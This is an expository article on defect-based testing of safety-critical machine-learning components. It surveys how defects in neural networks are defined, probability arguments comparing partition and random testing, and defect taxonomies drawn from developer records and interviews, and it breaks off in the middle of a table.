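# Defect-Based Testing of Safety-Critical Machine-Learning Components

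## What counts as a defect in a neural network

In defect-based testing, the tester starts from a list of the ways software tends to be wrong, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array, and writes tests that should expose each one. Safety engineers have begun to apply this method to neural networks in cars and trains. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes one such process for two networks, one that recognises stop signs and one that finds the railway track in a camera image. Each network, together with the steps that prepare its input and check its output, forms one component of a larger system. Listing a component's defects requires a definition of a defect, which is harder to settle for a neural network than for ordinary software.

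### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A sign recogniser takes in the pixels of an image and passes them through layers of simple units (neurons), each of which uses the weights to combine the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer produces a score for each type of sign. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. They collect images, have people label them, and run a program that compares the network's output with the label, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

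In traditional engineering every component has a written specification, but for a learned component a set of training examples takes its place, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The code of a network that recognises stop signs, for example, contains no description of a stop sign. Training examples can't cover every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. Training also favours common cases over rare ones, and the network can learn to rely on coincidences in the data. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

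A machine-learning component can be unsafe even when its code has no bugs. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) gives badly chosen training settings and an unrepresentative training set as two possible causes. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) names three places where a tester may have to look for defects: the data, the training program, and the software framework it runs on.

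### From mistake to failure

Suppose a team builds a stop-sign recogniser for cars that will drive through cold winters, but takes all its photographs between April and October. The table shows what happens next.

| Step | General meaning | Stop-sign recogniser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | Somebody does something wrong or leaves something out | The team takes no photographs in winter |
| Defect | A flaw in the data, code, training or trained model that can make the component behave wrongly | The training data hold no snow, and the trained network responds unreliably to it |
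| Triggering condition | A circumstance that brings the defect into play | Snow sticks to the face of a sign |
| Failure | Wrong behaviour that somebody can observe | The recogniser reports no stop sign |

The defect exists from the end of training, but the recogniser works well all summer. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* that a flaw causes a failure only when somebody uses the flawed part in a way that activates it.

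A failure of the component does not always cause the car to fail. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies to neural networks a causal chain that underlies much of safety engineering, and adds a further barrier after the network's output. Later processing steps may catch the error, for instance by comparing the output with a second calculation. Burton speaks of a safety-related failure only if these steps do not compensate for the error well enough and it can lead to an unsafe action. If the car also has a map of stop signs, it may still brake for the snowy sign.

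Whether the missing snow is a defect depends on where the car is supposed to drive. Engineers specify this as the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is specified to work, such as kinds of road, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic. If the ODD excludes snow, the recogniser does not need to read snowy signs. The car must then detect that it has left its ODD, and the National Academies point out that the detector may itself be a learned component that makes errors. If the ODD includes snow, the missing snow is a defect. Sahu and Carlan give inputs that lie inside the ODD but outside the distribution of the training data as an example of a defect specific to training data.

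### A mistake or an insufficiency

Researchers use "defect", and its near-synonyms "fault" and "bug", in two senses. In one, a defect results from something a person did. *TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) reports the definition behind the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues: a fault is a component's inadequacy for its task, caused by a human mistake during development or training.

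The other sense comes from ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as hardware faults and programming errors. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that are dangerous even though everything in them works as built. It calls the cause a "functional insufficiency", which can be either a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability, according to the standard's definition as quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an object detector that finds too few obstacles, a capability limit that can exist even if nobody made a mistake.

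The two senses overlap only partly. A distant stop sign in fog may cover a handful of pixels, and no amount of training data will make them legible, so a recogniser can be insufficient without anyone having made a mistake. One developer whom Humbatova and colleagues interviewed had mistakenly given a network too many neurons, which made training very slow, but such a network may still recognise signs perfectly well. The recogniser without snow in its training data fits both senses if the team's failure to collect images in snow counts as a mistake.

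Each definition has a weakness. *Arachne* (2019), which presents a method for repairing trained networks, questions the definition based on mistakes, because people introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and its developers expect some of it. Nobody can therefore document the causes as programmers document bugs. Because no such record exists, the *Arachne* experiments used deliberately undertrained networks, along with the errors that remained in fully trained ones. The definition based on "functional insufficiency" is circular. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) shows that ISO 21448 explains hazardous behaviour through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, but defines both by reference to hazardous behaviour. Somebody therefore has to decide separately how many missed signs are too many.

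The definition of a defect determines where a tester looks. Testers who think of defects as mistakes will read developers' bug reports, while those who think of them as insufficiencies will study the road, the weather and the camera. For testing, it seems most useful to call the flaw itself a defect, whether or not anyone is to blame, because a test can show that a recogniser misses snow-covered signs but not who failed to account for snow. It also seems most useful to keep "functional insufficiency" for a component's inability to do its task well enough in some conditions although nothing in it is broken.

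### Why one wrong prediction is not yet a defect

According to *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a wrong classification does not necessarily mean that a neural network has a bug, because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. The paper contrasts this with a calculator, where one wrong sum is enough to prove a bug. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, likewise treat errors as tolerable if their share stays within a statistical limit.

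Burton puts such a limit into a formula. Let A stand for the assumptions under which the component has to work (say, a stop sign stands within 50 metres in plain view) and G for the guarantee that its output must meet (it reports the sign). Ideally G would hold for every input that satisfies A. Since nobody can prove this for a realistic network, the requirement becomes a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

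The inputs occur with the same probabilities as in real use, and the acceptance criterion (AC) is the lowest success rate that the safety engineers will tolerate. With AC at 0.99, a sign recogniser may miss one sign in a hundred, so a single miss is almost no evidence that it fails the criterion. Requirements can also restrict how errors are distributed, for instance by capping the number in a row. A car takes many images of a sign as it approaches, so missing the sign in one image matters little unless it is missed in all the others too.

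An average can also hide a defect. If one stop-sign image in a hundred contains snow and the recogniser misses all of those, its overall miss rate rises by at most one percentage point. Wrong predictions point to a defect when they share some condition and occur under that condition more often than the requirement allows.

Counting wrong predictions is also misleading because a single flaw can produce thousands of them. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried to count causes instead. They used a second, general-purpose network to extract visual features from each image that the first had got wrong, added the correct and predicted labels, and used an algorithm to group similar cases. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, 9,270 wrong predictions yielded 85 groups. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and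 Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, use the same procedure and count a fault as found if the test set contains at least one image from its group.

These groups are estimates, because images that a second network represents similarly may fail for different reasons. Aghababaeyan and colleagues themselves call the method an approximation. They support it with earlier work on six networks, in which retraining on examples from each group significantly improved accuracy. That result shows that the groups are useful, though extra training on difficult images might well have helped regardless of how they were grouped.

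### Knowing the right answer and scoring the result

To call a prediction wrong, a tester needs to know the right one. Testers call the source of that knowledge the oracle. For a program that computes wages, the oracle may be a table in the contract. For an image, it is usually a label from a human annotator. Annotators leave objects out, draw boxes in the wrong place and choose wrong labels, so a correct prediction can fail the test. The requirement may also be vague. Burton notes that "detect a pedestrian in the road" still requires somebody to define what characterises a pedestrian, from what distance the component should detect one, and how much of the person may be hidden.

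Tests on altered images usually take their oracle, the expected output, from the original image's label. If a tester adds artificial snow to a photograph of a stop sign, the correct label is still assumed to be "stop sign". Ghamizi and colleagues describe this as a general assumption for small changes. It holds for light snow, but if the snow hides the whole sign, no driver could read it either, and a miss no longer counts as a defect in the recogniser in the same way.

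The false negative rate, a score that recurs in this field, is the share of present objects that the component misses. If 200 test images contain a stop sign and the recogniser misses the sign in 10 of them, the rate is 5%. Sahu and Carlan chose this score for their stop-sign recogniser because a missed sign may cause a worse accident than a false alarm.

Mean intersection over union suits segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as rail, road or sky. The intersection over union for one class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotator assigned to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned to it. If each marks 1,000 pixels as rail and 800 of these coincide, the result is 800 divided by 1,200, or about 67%. The score is the mean of this figure over all classes. Because every class counts equally, a fall in the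 score may come from poorly segmented vegetation as well as from missed rails, and the figures for each class are needed to tell which.

### Three ways to choose tests

A defect class is a named category of defects with a common cause or effect, such as "weather missing from the training data". The tester turns it into a defect model, a description precise enough to identify which inputs should expose the defect. According to Sahu and Carlan, a defect model divides all possible inputs into those that lead to wrong behaviour and those that do not, and the tester draws tests from the first group. The method works best where the same defects recur, because testers can only test for defects that someone has already thought of.

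Programmers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests execute. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by measuring the extent to which a set of test inputs activates the neurons. Testers can use it to decide whether a test set is adequate, adding inputs until coverage reaches a target. Other measures count conditions in the outside world, for example whether every pair of labels such as "night" and "rain" occurs in at least one image. Code coverage relies on the assumption that inputs which exercise the same code tend to succeed or fail together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for neural networks, and that a few inputs are usually enough to reach high neuron coverage.

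One method is to sample test inputs from the operational profile, which is the probability with which each kind of input occurs in real use. For a driving component, such a sample contains many dry roads and few blizzards. The tester can use the results to estimate how often the component will fail, which neither of the other methods allows directly. Nobody knows the exact profile for something as varied as road traffic, so Burton regards any measured failure rate as an approximation. The lower the tolerable failure rate, the more exact the estimate has to be, and dangerous conditions may be so rare that the sample contains hardly any.

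The scores from these methods measure different things. Sahu and Carlan expect measured performance to drop when a tester adds good defect-based tests, because these tests target weak spots. A false negative rate of 30% on such a test set therefore does not mean that the car will miss 30% of the signs on its route.

### From catalogue to verdict

Defect-based testing of a network begins with a catalogue of defect classes. For the stop-sign recogniser, the tester picks the entry on missing weather, compares the training data with the ODD, and finds that the ODD includes snow but the data do not. The tester then has a defect model specific enough for a test to refute: the recogniser will miss stop signs in falling or lying snow that it recognises without snow.

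The tester then needs test data, and can photograph signs in winter, search existing recordings for snow, or add artificial snow to images that the recogniser already handles. Adding artificial snow takes little effort and lets the tester compare the same sign with and without it, but it may not look like real snow in a camera image.

To reach a verdict, the tester compares the false negative rate in snow with the rate without snow and with the requirement. When Sahu and Carlan added snow, the false negative rate of an actual recogniser rose from 3.33% to 32.6%. Such an increase shows a weakness but not its cause. The training data might lack snowy images, the network might be too small for the task, or the snow might hide too much of the sign. Retraining with snowy images and testing again on new ones would help to distinguish these causes. If most of the misses disappear, the lack of snowy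 training images was probably the cause.

The tester then moves to the next class in the catalogue. Sahu and Carlan call a test set adequate when it uncovers defects from every safety-critical class the engineers have identified, so the standard depends on how complete the catalogue is. A recogniser could pass every test and still miss signs behind a dirty windscreen if the engineers had not listed that defect. For unlisted defects, Sahu and Carlan propose a monitor in the running system that checks for inputs unlike those in the data and keeps the component from acting on them.

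## Theory: when testing by defect class beats random testing

A computer can draw random test inputs with almost no human effort, but somebody has to work out defect classes by hand. The extra work is worthwhile only if the resulting tests find more defects, or more important ones, than random tests would. Researchers have studied this comparison for conventional software since the 1980s, mostly with probability theory. Much of their reasoning applies to any component that turns inputs into outputs, including a neural network.

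### Good tests and defect models

A good test reveals a potential defect at good cost, according to a definition by Alexander Pretschner that Holling adopts in *Defect-based Quality Assurance with Defect Models* (2016) and that also appears in the book chapter *Defect-based testing* (2017). The cost includes creating and running the test, tracing a failure to its cause, and repairing the cause. Textbooks used to define a good test as one that finds a fault, but Holling points out that a perfect program would then have no good tests, although its developers would still want to test it. Under Pretschner's definition, a test in snow can be good even if the stop-sign recogniser passes it, as long as snow could plausibly cause failures and the images were cheap enough to get.

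A defect model describes potential defects and the inputs that would reveal them. Pretschner, Holling and colleagues (2013), in *A generic fault model for quality assurance*, define it as a change that turns correct programs into incorrect ones, a division of the possible inputs, or both. In Holling's example, a program should output 1 if x is less than 10 and 0 otherwise, but the programmer types "less than or equal to". The correct and incorrect versions differ only at x = 10, so only that input exposes the defect. Testers can also write a defect model without knowing the exact flaw. For example, many try the smallest and largest permitted values of each input, because experience suggests that programs often go wrong there.

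For a realistic program nobody can compute the exact set of failing inputs, so the tester has to work with a guess at it. Let D be the set of all inputs, F the failing ones, and A the ones that the tester expects to fail. Holling calls a defect model effective if

(size of the overlap of A and F) / (size of A) ≫ (size of F) / (size of D)

The failure rate must be far higher among the suspected inputs than among inputs in general. This condition can hold even if many of the suspected inputs work correctly.

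### The odds of finding a failure

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared random testing with partition testing, in which the tester divides the inputs into classes and takes some tests from each. If a program fails on a share θ of its inputs, the probability that n independent random tests find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)^n

If the tester instead takes n₁ tests from a class with failure rate θ₁, n₂ tests from a class with failure rate θ₂, and so on up to class K, the probability is

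1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

Suppose a stop-sign recogniser fails on 0.1% of its inputs in use. All of these failures happen in snow, and 1% of the inputs contain snow, so the failure rate in snow is 10%. The table compares four ways of testing the recogniser.

| Tests | Calculation | Chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random inputs | 1 − 0.999^100 | about 9.5% |
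| One input from each of 100 equally common classes, one of which is snow | 1 − 0.9 | 10% |
| 10 inputs with snow | 1 − 0.9^10 | about 65% |
| 10 inputs with fog, where the recogniser never fails | 1 − 1^10 | 0% |

Random testing would need about 1,050 tests to be as likely to find a failure as the 10 tests in snow. The advantage comes from knowing which class to test. Dividing the inputs into 100 classes and testing each once gains almost nothing over random testing, even though one class contains every failure. If a tester only suspects that snow causes failures, ten tests there are still more likely to find one than ten random tests, as long as the suspicion has more than about a 1.5% chance of being right. They are more likely to find one than a hundred random tests if that chance is above about 15%.

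Dividing the inputs badly can make testing by class worse than random testing. Holling illustrates this with a model by Weyuker and Jeng, using a program with 100 possible inputs, 8 of which fail, and a tester who can run two tests. Two random tests find a failure with a probability of about 15%. If one class consists of exactly the 8 failing inputs, one test per class is certain to find a failure. If one class consists of a single harmless input and the other of the remaining 99, the probability drops to about 8%, because one of the two tests always goes to the harmless input.

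Hamlet and Taylor found partition testing's weak results counterintuitive and ran simulations to check them. In one series, they took one test from each of 25 classes, a few of which failed on almost every input while the rest seldom failed. Random testing with the same number of tests was at least 80% as effective in every variation they tried. The gap widened somewhat when they made the failure-prone classes rarer in use. In another simulation, random inputs seldom reached 24 of the classes. When the overall failure rate was low, partition testing was clearly better if each of these classes had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing was better if that chance was 0.1%.

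Hamlet and Taylor had also expected partition testing to depend on whether all the inputs in a class behave alike. This mattered much less than the failure rate. Making the bad classes more mixed reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%. They therefore recommend a few narrow classes built around expected failures, and doubt methods that aim to cover every part of a program regardless of where it is likely to fail. Pretschner and colleagues similarly doubt structural coverage, which testers often use because it is easy to implement. They see no compelling evidence that it finds faults better than random testing, and propose deriving tests from fault models instead.

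One of Holling's experiments is consistent with this. A tool searched for the worst behaviour of software controllers by spreading test points over regions of the input space. With 2,000 points in total, using 144 regions instead of 4 only marginally changed how consistently repeated runs found the worst case. Holling tentatively concludes that adding test points helps more than adding regions.

### Where the suspicions come from

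The tester's prior knowledge is therefore decisive. Hamlet and Taylor suggest "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the routines most likely to cause trouble: those written by the least experienced programmer, those with a history of failure, those changed late in the project, and those their own author is uneasy about. Anyone who checked the dates on the training photographs would likewise suspect the winter-blind recogniser from the previous section.

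Such knowledge usually stays in the heads of individual engineers, and the tests vary with whoever writes them. Holling proposes a life cycle for defect models to get it out:

1. Elicit defects, mainly by interviewing engineers about what usually goes wrong.
2. Classify them to find the ones that are common, recurring or severe.
3. Describe the chosen defects precisely as defect models.
4. Turn each model into a tool or checklist that produces tests.
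5. Assess whether the tool finds the intended defects at a reasonable cost.
6. Maintain the collection as people, products and technology change.

The tool 8Cage carries out the middle steps for models in Simulink, a graphical language for designing control software. It searches a model for places where defects reported by engineers, such as division by zero, could occur. It then tries to generate an input that triggers the defect. If the input makes the model fail, the developer has evidence of a real defect rather than a warning about suspicious code.

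Holling tested the tools but not the maintenance step, which no organisation had tried when the thesis was written. This gap matters because a defect model can go out of date. Holling expects engineers to stop making a mistake once a tool has shown it to them often enough, and a new programming language may make it impossible. A textbook chapter, *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), likewise states that any conclusion about software quality depends on the quality of the fault model, and recommends building such models from data about real faults. It also discusses the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which catch simple flaws will catch complex ones too.

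### Finding defects and estimating reliability

The calculations so far treat every failure as equally worth finding. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) instead evaluates testing methods by how often the program will still fail after the developers have repaired everything the tests exposed. It distinguishes debug testing, which looks for defects so that developers can remove them, from operational testing, which exercises the program as its users will. Testing by defect class is a kind of debug testing.

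Operational testing draws its inputs from the operational profile, which assigns a probability Q(t) to every possible input t. The failure rate in use, θ, is the sum of Q(t) over all the inputs that fail, and the probability of N uses without a failure is (1 − θ)^N. Burton's acceptance criterion for neural networks limits the same quantity, expressed as a success rate. Frankl and colleagues note that even a crude profile takes considerable effort to produce.

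Suppose a program has several defects. Defect i makes a share qᵢ of real uses fail, and each debug test has a probability dᵢ of exposing it. A defect survives only if all T tests miss it, so the expected failure rate after repairs is

- with debug testing: the sum of qᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)^T over all defects
- with operational testing: the sum of qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)^T over all defects

Debug testing does better if its tests expose defects more readily than ordinary use would, especially defects with a large qᵢ. But it can find many defects that hardly ever matter. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which debugging appears to succeed but does users almost no good.

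In one example, a program has six defects. One makes 1% of uses fail and the other five 0.1% each, so the failure rate is 1.5%. The developers want to reduce it to 1% and can run six tests. Operational testing has only about a 9% chance of exposing any defect and about a 6% chance of reaching the target. A debug tester instead runs one test from each of six classes of inputs, each containing one defect. In the five classes with minor defects, half of all inputs fail, so the tester's intuition is very good there. In the class with the major defect, only 1% fail. This tester has a 97% chance of exposing at least one defect but only a 4% chance of reaching the target, slightly worse than the operational tester.

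The authors admit that the example is somewhat contrived. If the debug tester's intuition about the minor defects had been perfect, the same six tests would certainly have reached the target. In another example, debug testing delivers the more reliable program at first, but operational testing overtakes it after about 1,300 tests, so it may make sense to use both methods at different stages. The examples still show that the number of defects found is a poor measure of how much safer or more reliable a program has become.

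The consequences of failure are an important argument for testing safety-critical components by defect class. Frankl and colleagues leave them out, measuring a defect's importance only by how often it causes a failure. A recogniser that misses one stop sign in a million at a busy crossing may be worse than one that often misses signs in empty car parks. Hamlet and Taylor, though critical of partition testing, consider it the only way to target catastrophic failures that are too rare to show up before it is too late. A tester can build a class around such a failure by working backwards from the accident it could cause.

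### Why defect-based tests give no failure rate

The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in the separate classes:

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₖθₖ

Here pᵢ is the share of real inputs that belong to class i. Defect-based tests can at best estimate the failure rates θᵢ of the classes the tester has chosen. They provide neither the weights pᵢ nor the failure rates of the other classes.

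The stop-sign recogniser that Sahu and Carlan tested had a false negative rate of 3.33% without snow and 32.6% with artificial snow. If real snow has the same effect, the overall rate is about 3.6% when 1% of the signs on a car's route are in snow, and about 9.2% when 20% are. The test results can't show which rate applies without information about the route.

Passing every defect-based test doesn't provide a failure rate either. Hamlet and Taylor observe that once developers have repaired the faults a set of tests exposed, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance.

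A claim about the failure rate needs a sample from the operational profile. To claim with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the tester has to show that a component with exactly that failure rate would probably have failed during the test. The chance that it passes N independent tests is 0.9999^N, and this must be no more than 5%:

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

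So the claim requires about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 47,000. Using the same formula, Hamlet and Taylor calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million requires about 4.6 million successful tests. One successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 25. They stress that no clever choice of classes can make up for such a difference.

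The tests also have to be independent. A camera that records 30 images a second collects 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but they all show the same few streets in the same weather. For programs that react to a stream of inputs, Frankl and colleagues suggest treating a whole sequence as a single test. For the recogniser, this could mean counting each approach to a stop sign as one test, so 30,000 tests would require a great deal of driving.

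### Which assumptions hold for neural networks

The theory of defect models assumes that the same defects recur. For conventional software, Holling supports this with 43 interviews in four industrial settings, in which engineers from different companies and industries described similar defects. Developers of neural networks seem to repeat mistakes too, since Humbatova and colleagues were able to sort them into a taxonomy. But a recurring mistake is useful to a tester only if it points to particular inputs. A badly chosen training setting may make a network slightly worse at everything, which leaves the tester no specific inputs to target. If the training data has a gap, such as a lack of snowy scenes, the tester knows which inputs to try. The theory therefore fits defects in training data better than defects in the training program.

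Even then, the failing region has no clear boundary. The recogniser reads some snowy signs and misses others, and nobody can predict which. Hamlet and Taylor's formula also requires classes that don't overlap, but an image taken in snow at night belongs to two. They suggest treating the overlap as a separate class, which quickly multiplies the number of classes. The unclear boundary is less of a problem, because they found that a high failure rate matters more than uniform behaviour within a class.

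A bigger difference is that failures of neural networks are easy to find. With a false negative rate of 3.33%, a random sample of 100 stop signs has about a 97% chance of containing at least one miss. The chance of finding any failure at all, which Hamlet and Taylor calculated, is therefore a poor way to compare test methods. A better measure is how quickly a method reveals that one class has an unusually high failure rate.

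Testing by defect class does very well on this measure. Suppose the tester takes 20 independent images with snow and raises the alarm if the recogniser misses four or more signs. The probability of an alarm is about 93% if the false negative rate in snow is 32.6%, and less than 1% if snow makes no difference and the rate is 3.33%. With snow in 1% of inputs, a random sample would need about 2,000 images to include 20 with snow, and the tester would still have to think of sorting them by weather.

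Repairs are less predictable in networks than in ordinary programs. Frankl and colleagues assume that each repair removes a set of failures and adds no new ones, which they consider a simplification even for ordinary programs. Retraining a network shifts weights that all its inputs share, so a network retrained to read snowy signs may get worse at reading signs in rain. A defect that developers have removed can also return with the next round of training, so I expect old defect-based tests to keep more of their value for networks than Hamlet and Taylor's argument suggests.

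Finally, Frankl and colleagues assume a perfect oracle, meaning that the tester notices every failure. Hamlet and Taylor regard very large random tests as impractical unless a machine can judge the results. If the oracle is a set of human labels and 1% of them are wrong, the wrong labels alone produce about 300 apparent failures in a test of 30,000 images. A recogniser that fails once in 10,000 images would add about three real failures. Somebody would have to check all the disagreements to find them, whereas checking the labels of 20 snowy images takes a few minutes.

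## Defect catalogues built from developers' records and interviews

Testers need far fewer tests if they know where a component is likely to be weak. People who build neural networks have some of this knowledge. They ask for help on Stack Overflow, a programming question site, and they discuss errors and store fixes on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. Since 2018, researchers have sorted such records into defect catalogues. Several later teams have compared their own collections with the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues, which also draws on interviews with developers.

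### Reading the records and asking the developers

Humbatova and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three popular frameworks for building neural networks. After removing tutorials and personal, inactive or unpopular projects, they had 564 left. Of 100 randomly chosen items they inspected from the projects' records, 97 dealt with ordinary programming errors unrelated to neural networks, so they drew up a list of 105 words, such as "layer" and "tensor", and dropped every item that contained none of them. From Stack Overflow they took the most viewed questions that had an accepted answer.

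They then read 1,059 items: 477 Stack Overflow discussions, 271 GitHub issues and proposed changes, and 311 completed code changes. At least two researchers independently labelled each item with the cause of the problem. Only 149 items described a fault specific to neural networks. From these, the researchers derived 65 narrow ("leaf") categories, which they grouped into broader ones. They stopped when a round of reading produced no new broad category, but that round still added 13 narrow ones, so more reading would probably have lengthened the list.

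Written records of this kind mostly concern code. To learn about other problems, Humbatova and colleagues interviewed 20 people, half of them researchers and half practitioners, for 37 minutes on average. They first asked what problems and bugs each person had faced, then asked about particular topics such as training data. The interviews supplied 226 of the 375 faults in the finished taxonomy, and 27 of its 92 leaf categories came only from the interviews. Each interview "fault" is a passage in which somebody mentions a problem, so these counts reflect what developers remember, not how often each problem occurs.

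The taxonomy has five top-level categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The type, size and layers of the network | A team assumed that each half of its network needed at least four layers, but half as many worked better |
| Tensors and inputs | Arrays of numbers (tensors) with the wrong shape, type or format | A developer used an array with its rows and columns swapped |
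| Training | The data, their labels and preparation, and the training procedure | Annotators gave training examples the wrong labels |
| GPU usage | The graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations | A program refers to the wrong processor |
| API | Calls to the framework's functions | A program leaves out a necessary call or makes it in the wrong place |

Training is by far the largest category. It includes settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step shifts the weights. One interviewee had seen accuracy change by 10 to 15% after altering the learning rate by a factor of ten or a hundred. The category also includes missing data augmentation, where developers have not added altered copies of images to the training data. Another interviewee had used augmentation to make a network work better in low light.

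In 2018 Yuhao Zhang and colleagues sorted 175 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow into seven root causes. In 2019 Islam and colleagues classified bugs from five frameworks with a scheme adapted from one Boris Beizer published for ordinary software in 1984. Humbatova and colleagues later calculated that 79 of their 92 leaf categories have no counterpart in the 2018 list. Some of the 79 only subdivide older classes such as "incorrect model parameter or structure", which is broad enough to hold several of them.

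### What developers don't write down

The written records and the interviews gave very different results. The table shows how often some of the most common defects came up in each.

| Defect | Written records | Interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor with the wrong shape | 21 | 5 |
| Layer that receives input of the wrong shape | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong use of the framework's functions | 10 | 0 |
| Missing preprocessing of training data | 11 | 22 |
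| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels for training data | 1 | 12 |

A likely reason is that a program with a wrongly shaped tensor usually stops with an error message, which the developer can paste into a question. Other users can't supply missing photographs. Humbatova and colleagues similarly explain that developers can seldom solve training problems by posting a question. They also interviewed some of the most active answerers on Stack Overflow, who all agreed that the questions there don't fully represent the problems of real projects. One attributed many of the questions to beginners who hadn't understood the documentation.

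To check the taxonomy, the researchers asked 21 other developers whether they had met each of 15 groups of faults. Thirteen of the groups were familiar to at least half of them. Problems with training data were the most familiar, at 95%. Of the developers who rated these problems, 61% called them critical and 78% said they took a lot of effort to find and fix. For wrong tensor shapes, 21% chose "critical" and nobody reported a lot of effort. With so few respondents, one person's answer shifts a percentage by about five points, but these gaps are much larger. The written records therefore mostly cover defects that developers find easy to fix, and include very little about the ones they consider most serious. A catalogue compiled only from GitHub and Stack Overflow would have left out "not enough training data" altogether, although gaps in the data show a tester most directly which inputs to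 test.

### What newer architectures added

Humbatova and colleagues collected their material before most developers had moved to attention-based networks. For each input, such a network calculates how much each part, such as a word or a patch of an image, draws on the other parts. A mask specifies which parts the network should ignore.

*Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2025) classifies 555 faults that developers reported between 2021 and 2024. About 28% fitted existing categories for neural networks and 20% were ordinary programming errors. The paper defines seven new categories for the remaining 52%. Masking errors were the most common, making up a quarter of the attention-specific faults. Others affect how the network records the order of its inputs, or the cache where it stores intermediate results for reuse.

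As a check, Jahan and colleagues examined 384 faults from older kinds of network and found none in the seven new categories. This result is of limited value because each category refers to a part of the attention mechanism, and a network without that mechanism can't have a defect in it. The 52% figure also depends on the search, which looked for words such as "attention" and "transformer". Still, the figure shows that a tester who relied only on the 2019 taxonomy would have no specific entry for many of the problems that developers of attention-based networks report.

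About 64% of the attention-specific faults caused an obvious error such as a crash. Another 22% were silent, meaning the program ran but gave wrong or unexpected results, and 14% showed only after long operation or in rare conditions. According to Jahan and colleagues, silent and delayed symptoms were about twice as common as in the older networks.

One silent fault caused the widely used language model BERT to produce wrong output without a warning. When BERT used its cache with a certain method of recording word order, it assigned wrong positions to new words. A tester who knows of this category can run the same text with the cache on and off. The outputs should agree apart from rounding, so nobody has to label the right answer. Masking errors allow a similar test. When a program processes several inputs together, a faulty mask can let information leak from one into another, so the tester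 can process each input alone and then in a group, and compare the outputs.

Training very large networks requires many processors, which creates further opportunities for error. Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, analysed 849 problems reported by users of three specialised frameworks. They found 34 kinds of symptom and 28 root causes, and concluded that 45.1% of the symptoms occur only in distributed systems. Many of these problems prevent a component from being produced. About a quarter of the reports concerned installing or loading the framework, and another 9% concerned setting up communication between processors.

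Other problems can remain in the finished product. Ma and colleagues describe networks that gave inconsistent results when the framework divided them among several processors. Tests on a single processor in the laboratory would miss this inconsistency, so the tester should use the product's hardware arrangement.

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies 308 repaired bugs in the same three frameworks. The most common symptoms included crashes and programs that ran normally but produced wrong output. In one case, the code that loads training examples kept loading the same ones. If this happened to the stop-sign recogniser, a tester comparing the dataset with the operational design domain would find plenty of images with snow, even though the network had never been trained on any. Yu and colleagues also found that nearly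 every root cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms, so a symptom alone seldom identifies the defect.

### From a category to test inputs

How useful a category is to a tester depends on how its defects become visible. If a layer expects an array of 5 by 10 numbers and receives one of 5 by 5, the program normally crashes on its first run, so the developer will have fixed the defect long before a tester receives the component. A few crashes, however, occur only on unusual inputs. Jahan and colleagues describe attention software that failed when an input exceeded its maximum length, and a tester can check for this with the longest input that the specification allows.

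Some silent defects affect every input. One developer whom Humbatova and colleagues interviewed had loaded data with the channels (typically the red, green and blue values in an image network) in the wrong position in the array. The program ran anyway, and the developer never understood how. Finding such a defect requires looking inside the component, but it doesn't require special images. The tester would only need to pass one known image through the preparation steps and compare the resulting array with the expected one.

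Defects that affect results for only some inputs need more thought. An example is an unsuitable loss function, the formula that measures the network's error during training. One interviewee had to replace a loss function that "can predict one class very well and then screws up the other ones". Suppose the stop-sign recogniser learns from 10,000 images of road signs, of which only 100 show stop signs. Blur has reduced 20 of the stop signs and 99 of the other signs to reddish smudges. The network can't tell the smudges apart, so it has to give them all the same answer.

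| Answer for every smudge | Stop signs missed | Other signs mistaken for stop signs | Total error if all mistakes count equally | Total error if a missed stop sign counts 99 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
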